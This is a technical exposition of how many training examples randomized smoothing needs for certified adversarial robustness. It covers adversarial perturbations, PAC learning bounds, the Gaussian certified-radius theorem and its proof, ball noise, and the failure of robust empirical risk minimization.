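# How Many Training Examples Certified Robustness by Randomized Smoothing Needs

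## Background: adversarial perturbations, PAC learning and three kinds of sample

A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input such as an image. Randomized smoothing builds classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs a trained classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. The proof of stability holds for any trained classifier, even an inaccurate one. Whether the returned label is correct depends on the training, and therefore on the number of labelled examples used. Statistical learning theory studies how much data a learning algorithm needs before its results carry over to new cases.

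### Adversarial perturbations

Provable stability matters because image classifiers turned out to be unstable. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that deliberately chosen changes, too small to notice, could change a neural network's correct answer to a wrong one on every image the researchers tried.

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, labelled the original a panda with 60% confidence. The researchers then moved every pixel value by 0.007 in whichever direction would increase the network's error, and GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with 99% confidence. A change of 0.007 is about the smallest that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and Goodfellow wrote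 in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that it was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture.

Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a network's output. A linear unit multiplies each of $d$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $a$, and an adversary pushes every input by $\eta$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\eta a d$. This can be large even when $\eta$ is small, because an image has many thousands of inputs. Random pushes mostly cancel. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reports that, for a small network trained on handwritten digits, deliberate distortions averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 caused no errors and noise with standard deviation 0.3 caused an error rate of 4.3%. Smoothing exploits this difference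 between the effects of random and deliberate changes.

To prove anything, one has to fix what the adversary may do. The perturbation set $U(x)$ is the set of points that the adversary may substitute for $x$, usually a ball of radius $r$:

$$U(x) = \{z : \|z - x\| \le r\}.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|$ sets how one measures distance. For the panda it is the largest change to any one pixel value; for smoothing with Gaussian noise it is ordinary Euclidean distance. The robust error of a classifier $h$, when examples $(x, y)$ come from a distribution $D$, is then

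$$R_U(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{there is a } z \in U(x) \text{ with } h(z) \ne y\big].$$

The adversary can search the whole perturbation set $U(x)$ of a randomly drawn example $x$, so the classifier makes a mistake on $x$ if it gives even one point in that set the wrong label. If the adversary can do nothing, so that $U(x)$ contains only $x$, the rate of these mistakes is the ordinary error rate.

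The two error rates can differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% once each pixel could change by 0.25. Their attack is the worst possible one for a linear classifier, so 99% is the robust error on those digits. For a deep network, an attack gives only a lower bound on the robust error, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) described every defence its researchers had tested as vulnerable to an attacker who knew how the defence worked. These failures are a large part of why people wanted proofs of robustness.

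### Learning from examples

The standard theory of how much data a learner needs is *probably approximately correct* learning, or PAC learning. There is an unknown distribution $D$ over labelled examples. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, use medical images labelled 1 if they show a certain abnormality and 0 if they do not. There is a hypothesis class $H$, a set of classifiers that serves as the standard of comparison, for instance all the neural networks of one fixed design. The learner receives $m$ examples drawn independently from $D$ and outputs a classifier $\hat h$. Writing $R$ for the error rate, the learner succeeds with $m$ examples if, for every distribution $D$,

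$$\Pr\Big[R(\hat h) \le \inf_{h \in H} R(h) + \varepsilon\Big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

In "probably approximately correct", "approximately" refers to $\varepsilon$, the excess error allowed, and "probably" to $\delta$, the allowed probability of drawing a training set that leads to a larger excess error. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of training sets must lead to a classifier within one percentage point of the best in the class. The training sample complexity is the smallest training set size $m$ that achieves this. The condition must hold for every distribution, so the hardest one determines the sample complexity, and an easy distribution may need far fewer examples.

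How hard a class is to learn depends on its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis and written $v$ throughout. This is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold hypothesis $h_t$ on a line labels a number $x$ with 1 if $x \ge t$ and with 0 otherwise. A single point can receive either label, depending on which side of it $t$ falls. Two points $a < b$ can receive 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1, but not 1 and 0, because a threshold at or below $a$ is also below $b$. So thresholds have $v = 1$. Intervals, which label the points inside them 1 and all others 0, can produce all four patterns on two points, but on three they cannot label the outer two 1 and the middle one 0, so $v = 2$. Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have $v = d + 1$.

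The argument is short for thresholds. Suppose every label follows a true threshold $t^*$, and the learner places its own threshold at the smallest training example with label 1 (if it has none, it labels everything 0). It can then err only between $t^*$ and its own threshold. If a training example falls in the interval just above $t^*$ that holds a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, the error is at most $\varepsilon$. All $m$ examples miss this interval with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which is at most $\delta$ once $m \ge \ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 300 examples.

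The assumption that some hypothesis in the class makes no errors at all defines the *realizable* setting. In the *agnostic* setting there is no such assumption: the labels may be noisy, or the class may simply lack the right classifier, and the learner has to come close to the best of an imperfect lot. For a non-trivial class the sample complexities, up to constant factors, are

$$m \asymp \frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ (realizable)}, \qquad m \asymp \frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ (agnostic)}.$$

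Every bound on robust learning and on smoothing has to be compared with these two bounds. Ignoring constants, for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a class with $v = 100$ needs on the order of 10,000 examples in the realizable setting and a million in the agnostic setting.

The extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$ arises because imperfect classifiers are hard to rank. Choosing between two hypotheses with error rates of 50% and 50% minus $\varepsilon$ is like telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one. The average of $m$ tosses fluctuates by about $1/(2\sqrt m)$, which falls below $\varepsilon$ after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses. Removing label noise does not always help. Ben-David and colleagues recount a 2014 result by Ben-David and Urner that for every $v$ there is a class that still needs order $v/\varepsilon^2$ examples when each input has one fixed label, provided the true labelling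 may lie outside the class.

The optimal upper bound for the realizable setting took decades to find. The obvious method, empirical risk minimization, picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training set. It is optimal in the agnostic setting, as Zou (2026) recalls in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, but its general guarantee in the realizable setting has an extra logarithmic factor. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, gave the first algorithm without that factor. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, then showed that bagging, a much older and simpler method, also avoids it. Bagging trains many classifiers on random subsamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

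A single formula covers both settings and everything in between. Writing $R^*$ for the error of the best hypothesis in the class, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner with

$$R(\hat h) \le R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(v + \log(1/\delta))}{m}} + \frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

The square-root term vanishes when $R^* = 0$, which leaves the realizable rate, and dominates when $R^*$ is a sizeable constant, which gives the agnostic rate. A matching lower bound means that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. However, the constant in the proof of the upper bound is $7 \cdot 10^8$, so even for a class with $v = 1$ and $R^* = 0$, the bound drops below 1 and becomes informative only with more than a billion examples. Bounds of this type show how the number of examples needed grows with $v$ and $1/\varepsilon$,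 but they are no use for deciding how many images to collect.

### Proper and improper learners

A *proper* learner must output a member of $H$, while an *improper* learner may output any classifier, though it is still compared with the best member of $H$. Empirical risk minimization is proper. Voting is usually improper, because a vote among members of a class can fall outside the class. For example, the majority vote of the intervals $[0,4]$, $[0,1]$ and $[3,4]$ assigns label 1 on $[0,1]$ and $[3,4]$ but label 0 between them, which no single interval does. A smoothed classifier is also the result of a vote, so smoothing is generally improper too.

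The distinction between proper and improper learners hardly matters in ordinary learning, because empirical risk minimization, which is proper, needs at most a logarithmic factor more examples than the best learner. With an adversary, the distinction can determine whether learning is possible. Montasser (2026) notes in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that for some classes with $v = 1$, no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it gets.

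The definition of robust PAC learning is the one above with the robust error $R_U$ replacing the error rate $R$ throughout. "Robustly realizable" then means that some hypothesis in $H$ has zero robust error. This is a stronger condition than ordinary realizability because the data must also lie at least the radius $r$ from that hypothesis's decision boundary.

A learner with low ordinary error can still have high robust error. Suppose half the data lie evenly between $-1.5$ and $-1$ with label 0, the other half lie evenly between 1 and 1.5 with label 1, and the adversary may move a point by 0.9. A threshold at 0 has zero robust error. A learner that puts its threshold at the smallest example with label 1 ends up a little above 1, with almost no ordinary error. But the adversary can move every point labelled 1 below that threshold, so the robust error is one half, and more training data only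 moves the threshold closer to 1. The learner fails because it optimizes only ordinary error. Whether correcting this requires more examples was an open question until 2026. Montasser then proved for the realizable setting that it increases the number of examples needed, in the worst case over distributions, by at most a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved this for both settings in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*.

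### Three counts that all go by the name "samples"

Randomized smoothing starts from a base classifier $h$, which one may train in any way at all. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns, at an input $x$, the label that $h$ gives most often to noisy copies of $x$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[h(x + \xi) = c\big], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed this Gaussian version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and gave the exact radius within which the vote cannot change. Papers on the method use the word "samples" for three different things.

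| Count | What it counts | What depends on it | Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m$, training examples | labelled examples used to train $h$ | how well $h$ labels noisy copies of inputs outside the training set | the ImageNet training set |
| $n$, noise draws | noisy copies of one input | how large a radius one can certify at that input, and how confidently | 100 to guess the winning label, then 100,000 to certify it |
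| $N$, test points | held-out labelled examples | how precisely one knows the share of inputs that $g$ gets right and certifies | 500 images |

In practice, noise draws are by far the most numerous of the three kinds of sample. Certifying 500 images took about 50 million runs of the base classifier and, at 110 seconds an image, about 15 hours. These runs did not improve the classifier, but they needed no labels, so only computing time limits how many can be done.

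Test points need labels, but the number required depends only on the precision one wants, whether the classifier is a threshold on a line or a network with a billion weights. Cohen and colleagues found that 49% of their 500 images were both correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5. The standard error of that figure is about 2.2 percentage points, and using 2,000 images would halve it.

Only training examples can improve the classifier. Suppose there are two labels and $h$ gives the right one to 40% of the noisy copies of some image. With more noise draws, we can be more confident that the majority vote goes to the wrong label, and can even certify a radius around that wrong answer. More test points give a better estimate of how common such images are. Correcting the errors requires training a better base classifier, and how much data that takes depends on the hypothesis class, the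 noise and the geometry of the inputs. The theorem behind the certified radius doesn't determine this amount, because it holds for every base classifier, however badly trained, so a separate theory is needed.

### A guarantee about most inputs and a certificate for one

Robust PAC learning and randomized smoothing give different kinds of robustness guarantee. A PAC bound guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, the classifier will correctly label all but a small share of future examples everywhere in their perturbation sets, but it does not identify the exceptions. Randomized smoothing gives a certificate for a single prediction. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2023) defines a certificate as a guarantee that all points within a certain radius of a given test point receive the same label as that point. The label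 need not be correct, so a classifier that gives every image the same label qualifies for a certificate of infinite radius at every input.

The failure probabilities also cover different events. In a PAC bound, $\delta$ covers the single draw of the training set, while in smoothing each certificate has its own small risk that the noise draws were misleading. Cohen and colleagues set this risk at 0.001 per input.

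A classifier can therefore have certificates without being accurate. It can also be robustly accurate on nearly all inputs even though nobody who uses it can certify a single prediction. For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, the true label is always 1, and the adversary can move a point by at most 0.005. The classifier returns 1 everywhere except at one point $s$, where it returns 0. The adversary can cause a mistake only by moving an input onto $s$, which is possible only for inputs within 0.005 of $s$. These inputs make up at most 1% of the data, so the robust error is at most 0.01 wherever $s$ is.

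Suppose a user can submit inputs and read off labels but cannot look inside the program, and wants to certify the prediction at 0.3. The user has to rule out that $s$ lies between 0.295 and 0.305. Even if a thousand queries in that range all return 1, $s$ could be at any of the infinitely many points between them. No finite number of queries can therefore justify a certificate at 0.3 or at any other input, even though at least 99% of the predictions are robust.

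Someone who could read $s$ out of the program could certify those 99% at once. With a large neural network, even the owner has little advantage over the user, because reading the weights does not reveal where the bad points are. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reported that exact verification methods could handle networks only up to moderate size, about 100,000 activations. The example is contrived, but Ashtiani and colleagues point to earlier work with other cases in which certification is impossible unless one allows some slack in the radius.

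Smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier. When Gaussian noise is added to any input, the noisy copy has probability zero of landing exactly on $s$, so the smoothed classifier returns 1 everywhere, including at $s$. Instead of searching for a single bad point, the user only has to estimate how often $h$ returns 1 on noisy copies of 0.3. A finite number of draws can give that estimate to any desired precision, though never with certainty. A real base classifier errs on whole regions, and the certified radius then depends on how often noisy copies land in them.

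## How a vote over noisy copies yields a certified radius

When an adversary moves an input a short distance, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it and still largely overlaps the old cloud. A base classifier that gave one label to nearly all the old copies must then give the same label to many of the new ones. The certified radius is the distance at which that label could first lose its majority, and one can calculate it knowing only what share of the old copies the base classifier gave that label.

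### The theorem

Let $p_A$ be the probability that the base classifier $h$ gives a noisy copy of $x$ the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the second most common. Write $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal random number is at most $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ for its inverse, so that $\Phi(1.28) = 0.9$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed classifier returns the same label at every point whose distance from $x$ is less than

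$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

With two labels, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_A) = -\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, so the formula simplifies to $\rho = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of $p_A$ and an upper bound in place of $p_B$, so bounds estimated from noise draws are enough to apply it.

For $\sigma = 0.5$ and two labels, the radii are as follows.

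| $p_A$ | $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

Cutting the share of copies that vote wrongly from 10% to 1% adds 0.52 to the radius, and cutting it again to 0.1% adds only 0.38. The radius still has no upper limit. Gaussian noise can move a copy anywhere, so $p_A = 1$ is possible only if $h$ returns the same label almost everywhere, and then no perturbation can change the vote.

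These radii are much smaller than the distance the noise moves an image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has $d = 150{,}528$ coordinates, and noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves it by about $\sigma\sqrt d \approx 194$. But the adversary moves the image in one direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 along any one direction. A shift of length 1 is therefore two standard deviations, and the proof shows that the shift matters only through its length in standard deviations.

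### The worst base classifier is a half-space

Suppose there are two labels and the adversary moves $x$ to $x' = x + su$, where $u$ is a unit vector and $s$ is the distance. Let $A$ be the set of points to which $h$ gives the label that wins at $x$. We know only that a noisy copy $X$ of $x$ lands in $A$ with probability $p_A$, and we want the smallest possible probability that a noisy copy $X'$ of $x'$ lands in $A$.

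The first step is to compare the two clouds point by point. At a point $z$, the density of the noise around $x'$ divided by the density of the noise around $x$ is

$$\frac{\mu_{x'}(z)}{\mu_x(z)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{s\,u^\top(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The ratio depends on $z$ only through $u^\top(z - x)$, which is how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the adversary's move. The ratio increases with this distance.

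To make the vote at $x'$ as bad as possible, one should build $A$ from the points that are common around $x$ and rare around $x'$, which are the points with the lowest ratio. That gives the half-space

$$A^* = \{z : u^\top(z-x) \le c\}, \qquad c = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The noise along $u$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, so this choice of $c$ gives $A^*$ exactly the required probability $p_A$ around $x$.

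No other set does worse. Let $k$ be the density ratio on the boundary of $A^*$. Outside $A^*$ the ratio exceeds $k$, and inside it is at most $k$. Therefore, for any $A$ that $X$ hits with probability at least $p_A$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr[X' \in A] - \Pr[X' \in A^*] &= \Pr[X' \in A \setminus A^*] - \Pr[X' \in A^* \setminus A] \\
&\ge k\big(\Pr[X \in A \setminus A^*] - \Pr[X \in A^* \setminus A]\big) \\
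&= k\big(\Pr[X \in A] - p_A\big) \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, proved in 1933 for statistical tests that decide which of two distributions produced a single observation. Among all tests with the same rate of false alarms, the one that compares the density ratio with a fixed cut-off detects the alternative most often. Here the two distributions are the clouds around $x$ and $x'$, and the base classifier acts as the test.

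What remains is to compute the vote at $x'$ when the base classifier is this half-space. Measured from $x$ along $u$, the copies of $x'$ are normal with mean $s$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so

$$\Pr[X' \in A^*] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - s}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{s}{\sigma}\right).$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $s < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which proves the theorem for two labels. For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, a move of length 1 leaves the winning label with at least 63% of the vote. After a move of length 1.2, the guaranteed share is only 47%, so the certificate no longer applies.

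With more than two labels, one applies the lemma twice. After the input moves a distance $s$, the winning label has probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - s/\sigma)$, and any other label has probability at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + s/\sigma)$. The two bounds are equal when $s$ is the radius in the theorem.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is the best possible. The half-space is a possible base classifier, and it loses the vote when the input moves farther than $\rho$ in direction $u$. Certifying a radius larger than $\rho$ therefore requires knowing more about $h$ than $p_A$ and $p_B$.

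Earlier certificates were much smaller. Lecuyer and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), added a layer of noise to a neural network, ran it repeatedly on the same input and chose the label with the highest average score. Their proof used inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of publishing statistics about a database so that changing one person's record hardly changes the distribution of the results. They applied these inequalities to changes in an image's pixels. Cohen and colleagues rewrote the resulting radius in their own notation, and for the three cases in the table above it is about 0.20, 0.28 and 0.28, compared with 0.64, 1.16 and 1.55. Even a unanimous vote would give only $0.57\sigma$. A bound that Li and colleagues derived from information theory, also in 2018, lies between the two. Surveys of the field still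 cover the privacy argument, including Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which has a section on it.

### How fast the vote can change

The last formula in the proof has an equivalent form that is often easier to use. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that $h$ gives some fixed label to a noisy copy of $x$. The proof shows that $\Phi^{-1}(p(x'))$ is at least $\Phi^{-1}(p(x)) - s/\sigma$. Exchanging $x$ and $x'$ gives the same bound in the other direction, so

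$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(p(x)) - \Phi^{-1}(p(x'))\big| \le \frac{\|x - x'\|}{\sigma}.$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ of the smoothed probability changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance the input moves. With two labels, this value starts at $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ for the top label, which loses its majority when the value reaches $\Phi^{-1}(1/2) = 0$. The input must therefore move at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ before the top label loses its majority, and this distance is again the certified radius.

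In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved this directly by bounding the slope of $p$. The slope in direction $u$ is the average of $u^\top\xi/\sigma^2$ over the noise draws $\xi$, where a draw counts as zero if $h$ does not return the label. Among all classifiers with the same $p$, the slope is steepest for one that returns the label on a half-space, because the draws that count are then exactly those with the largest $u^\top\xi$. That slope is $\frac{1}{\sigma}\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Dividing it by $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$ gives the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is $1/\sigma$. The proof also covers a network that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 instead of a definite label.

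The transformation by $\Phi^{-1}$ makes large radii possible. Salman and colleagues also proved that $p$ itself changes by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma \approx 0.8/\sigma$ per unit of distance. With that simpler bound alone, even a unanimous vote would have a certified radius of only $0.63\sigma$. This bound doesn't account for the fact that a probability close to 1 can fall only slowly at first, because the few wrongly labelled points must lie far out in the tail of the noise.

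### Linear classifiers gain nothing from smoothing

Linear classifiers provide a check on the theorem, because their true robustness is easy to calculate. Let $h(x)$ be the sign of $w^\top x + b$. The distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, called the margin, is $|w^\top x + b|/\|w\|$, and no shorter perturbation can change the label. For a noisy copy of $x$ the score is $w^\top x + b + \sigma\|w\|Z$, with $Z$ a standard normal number. Its sign agrees with that of $w^\top x + b$ with probability

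$$p_A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\sigma\|w\|}\right).$$

The probability $p_A$ is above one half for every $x$ off the boundary, so the smoothed classifier returns the same label as the base classifier $h$. Since $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) = |w^\top x + b|/\|w\|$, the certified radius equals the true margin.

For a linear classifier, the certified radius doesn't depend on the noise level. If an input has margin 1, the correct side gets 98% of the vote at $\sigma = 0.5$, 84% at $\sigma = 1$ and 69% at $\sigma = 2$, and the certified radius is exactly 1 in all three cases. More noise multiplies $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by a larger $\sigma$ but also lowers $p_A$, and the two effects cancel. All of a linear classifier's robustness therefore has to come from training.

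For other base classifiers, smoothing does change the predictions, and the certificate can be far too cautious. Cohen and colleagues constructed an example on a line, with $\sigma = 1$. Let $h$ return $-1$ between $-0.61$ and $0.61$, and $1$ everywhere else. At $x = 0$, about 46% of the noisy copies land in the interval, so the label 1 wins with 54%, and the certified radius is about 0.1. Moving $x$ in either direction only reduces the share of noisy copies in the interval, so the smoothed classifier returns 1 on the entire line and its true robust radius at 0 is infinite. The certificate has to be small because a half-space could also produce 54% of the vote, and $p_A$ alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

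### The noise error that a certificate allows

For the question of training data, the most useful form of the theorem is a condition on the base classifier's errors. Take an example $(x, y)$ with two possible labels. The noise error at $x$ is the probability that the base classifier mislabels a noisy copy:

$$q(x) = \Pr\big[h(x + \xi) \ne y\big], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If $q(x) < 1/2$, the correct label wins the vote with $p_A = 1 - q(x)$, and the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1 - q(x)) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q(x))$. This is at least $r$ exactly when $\Phi^{-1}(q(x)) \le -r/\sigma$. Since $\Phi$ is increasing, the smoothed classifier is correct at $x$ with a certified radius of at least $r$ if and only if

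$$q(x) \le \Phi(-r/\sigma).$$

One number therefore settles both correctness and robustness. The threshold falls quickly as the radius grows relative to the noise:

| $r/\sigma$ | Largest noise error allowed, $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ | Radius $r$ when $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 1.5 |

The base classifier may mislabel almost a third of the noisy copies at a radius of half a standard deviation, but only about one in 740 at three standard deviations. Adding more noise relaxes this requirement for a given $r$ but makes the noisy copies harder to label. For a linear classifier that labels $x$ correctly, the two effects cancel exactly, because its noise error is $\Phi(-\text{margin}/\sigma)$ and the condition therefore requires only that the margin be at least $r$.

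With more than two labels, the condition is still sufficient but no longer necessary. If the correct label gets 40% of the vote and no other label gets more than 10%, the theorem certifies a radius of $0.51\sigma$ even though the noise error is 60%. Cohen and colleagues did not certify such cases in their experiments. They set $p_B = 1 - p_A$ because they had observed that the votes lost by the winning label mostly go to a single runner-up. The threshold in the table therefore also applies to their ImageNet results, apart from the uncertainty in estimating $p_A$.

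The certified error at radius $r$ is now simply the share of inputs on which the noise error exceeds the threshold:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[q(x) > \Phi(-r/\sigma)\big].$$

The training question is then how many examples are needed to get the noise error below $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ on most inputs. A small average noise error does not guarantee this, because the errors may be spread across inputs in different ways. Suppose the base classifier mislabels 3% of all noisy copies. If the errors are spread evenly, every input has a noise error of 0.03, which is above the threshold of about 0.023 for $r = 2\sigma$, so no input is certified at that radius. If 5% of the inputs have a noise error of 0.6 and the rest have none, then 95% are certified at every radius. A learning algorithm that controls only the average has to push it well below the threshold to rule out the even spread.

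### Uniform noise in a ball

Most proofs about training use noisy copies drawn uniformly from a ball around the input instead of from a Gaussian. Ashtiani and colleagues, for example, define the smoothed classifier as the majority label over such a ball.

The certificate then depends on volumes. Suppose the ball has radius $\lambda$ and the adversary moves its centre from $x$ to $x'$. The base classifier can be wrong everywhere outside the first ball without any effect on the noise error at $x$, because no noisy copy of $x$ lands there. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, showed that the noise error at $x'$ can therefore be as large as

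$$q(x) + \text{the share of the second ball that lies outside the first},$$

or 1, if the sum is greater. The label is safe as long as this stays below one half. On a line, where the ball is an interval of length $2\lambda$, a move of length $s$ puts a share $s/(2\lambda)$ outside, and the certified radius is $\lambda(1 - 2q(x))$. The same authors proved that, among all regions of equal volume, a ball loses the least volume to a small Euclidean shift, which makes it the natural region for this kind of noise.

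Even a unanimous vote now has a finite radius, because one learns nothing about $h$ outside the ball. To compare the two kinds of noise, set $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{d+2}$, which gives each coordinate the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both cases. In high dimension, the formula of Yang and colleagues then gives these radii:

| Share of copies with the correct label | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise in a ball |
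|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1.28\sigma$ | $1.05\sigma$ |
| 0.99 | $2.33\sigma$ | $1.32\sigma$ |
| 0.999 | $3.09\sigma$ | $1.35\sigma$ |
| 1 | no limit | $1.35\sigma$ |

In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, ball noise did about as well as Gaussian noise but never better. The gap was probably smaller than in the table because the experiments used the best noise level for each radius, and a larger ball partly makes up for the cap.

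Ball noise is useful in learning theory because its size is bounded. In the earlier example with thresholds, every point lies at least 1 away from the threshold at 0. Uniform noise of at most 0.9 never moves a point across it, so this threshold labels every noisy copy correctly. The noisy data are therefore still realizable, and an ordinary learning algorithm can train on them with its usual guarantee. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves a point at 1 across the threshold 2.3% of the time. No threshold in the class then labels every noisy copy correctly, so the realizable bounds, which require fewer examples, no longer apply.

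Uniform noise also helps when an adversary picks the data points one at a time. Without noise, the difficulty of learning in this setting depends on the Littlestone dimension, which can be much larger than the VC dimension. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) recounts that moving each chosen point at random within a neighbourhood makes the difficulty depend on the VC dimension instead.

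Balls of different sizes also fit inside one another, and Ashtiani and colleagues build their certificate on this. They train with noise from a large ball of radius $(1+\gamma)r$ around $x$ and vote over small balls of radius $\gamma r$. Wherever the adversary moves $x$ within distance $r$, the small ball around the new point lies entirely inside the large one. If $h$ errs on a share $q$ of the large ball, the worst case is that all its errors fall in one small ball, where they make up a share of at most

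$$q\left(\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

in Euclidean space. If this is at most one third, the correct label wins every vote within distance $r$ of $x$. For $\gamma = 1$ the factor is 4 in the plane and 1,024 in ten dimensions, where $h$ may err on no more than one in 3,072 of the noisy copies.

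## Robust learning without smoothing: the benchmark for every bound

The base classifier may err on only one noisy copy in 3,072. To judge how much this requirement adds to the number of training examples, we have to know how many a learner would need without smoothing. The obvious way to learn without smoothing is robust empirical risk minimization, or RERM, which chooses the hypothesis in $H$ with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst perturbations an attack can find for each training image, is a practical approximation to RERM. RERM can fail completely, even for a class with $v = 1$, but a vote over many RERMs cannot. Both 2026 proofs that robustness increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor use such a vote.

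### How RERM fails

Ordinary empirical risk minimization works because, on a large enough training set, the measured error of every hypothesis in the class is close to its true error. How large the set must be depends on how many different patterns of right and wrong answers the class can produce on it, and the VC dimension limits that number. With an adversary, it depends instead on the patterns of robust errors. A hypothesis's pattern is the list of training examples whose perturbation sets contain a point it misclassifies. If these patterns have a finite VC dimension, RERM works with a number of examples proportional to it, but that dimension can be arbitrarily larger than $v$.

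Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed this with a simple construction. It starts with $k$ points whose balls of radius $r$ do not overlap. For each subset of these points, the class contains one hypothesis, which returns 0 at one "bad point" inside the ball around each member of the subset and 1 everywhere else. No two hypotheses share a bad point. For $k = 3$ there are eight hypotheses and 12 bad points, four in each ball.

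This class has $v = 1$. Two bad points of the same hypothesis always receive equal labels, and two bad points of different hypotheses never both receive 0, so no pair of points can receive all four labellings. But if all $k$ points have the true label 1, a hypothesis makes robust errors on exactly the members of its subset. Every subset occurs, so the class produces all $2^k$ patterns of robust errors, and $k$ can be arbitrarily large.

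To make a learner with $m$ examples fail, the same authors use $3m$ balls and keep only the hypotheses with bad points in exactly $m$ of them. The data lie evenly on the centres of $2m$ balls, all with label 1, and the learner does not know which $2m$. One hypothesis has all its bad points in the $m$ balls without data, so its robust error is zero. A proper learner must output one of the hypotheses that were kept. It sees at most $m$ of the centres with data, and the best it can do is choose a hypothesis with no bad points in the balls around them. At least half of the unseen balls contain data, so on average at least $m/2$ of the $m$ balls with bad points do too. This is a quarter of the $2m$ balls with data, so the expected robust error is at least 1/4. With 100 examples, 200 of the 300 balls contain data, and the adversary can cause an error in about 50 of them.

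This holds for any proper learner, including RERM. Montasser and colleagues then combined the classes for all values of $m$ into a single class, still with $v = 1$, that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

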